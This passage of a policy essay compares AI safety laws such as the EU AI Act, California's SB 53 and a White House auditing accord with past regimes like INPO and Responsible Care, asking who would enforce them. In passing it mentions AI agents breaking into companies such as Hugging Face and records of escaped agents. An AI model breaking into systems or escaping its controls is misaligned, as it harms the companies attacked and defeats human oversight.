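| Effect on conduct so far | Some: more tests and safeguards, but weaker promises to pause | Too early to judge: SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect a year later | Too early to judge: enforceable since August 2026 | Some: OpenAI fixed two flaws that CAISI found |

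The EU Act looks strongest on observation and penalties, provided the Commission uses its powers. California's law has the advantage of being easy to obey, but Downs and colleagues would probably see that as a reason to expect it to change little.

Most of these rules lack a group that would gain from enforcing them. Japanese women knew they were the people affected and what they stood to win, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm anyone, so no particular group has a reason to spend years in court over a missing risk assessment. Companies that AI agents have broken into, such as Hugging Face, have more reason to sue, as do businesses that depend on these models and insurers that would have to pay for the damage. If legislators let them, some probably would, although Proposition 65 suggests that developers might respond by publishing many useless warnings.

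AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO. In the 1980s American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies and regulators who set their prices, so one company could lend an engineer to another without helping a competitor. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its training runs would give away its most valuable secrets. AI companies do share some of the nuclear companies' fear, because OpenAI's break-in led to bills that would restrict all of them. But INPO's grades mattered largely because insurers and the NRC acted on them, and no comparable institutions back the external auditors in the White House accord. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient as the ones in Gujarat.

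It will be hard to tell whether any of these AI rules worked. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a separate law had made chemical plants report their emissions since 1987, two years before the programme began. Before SB 53 took effect, no law made AI developers keep a comparable public record of failed safeguards or escaped agents, so there will be no earlier figures to compare with California's first totals of incident reports.
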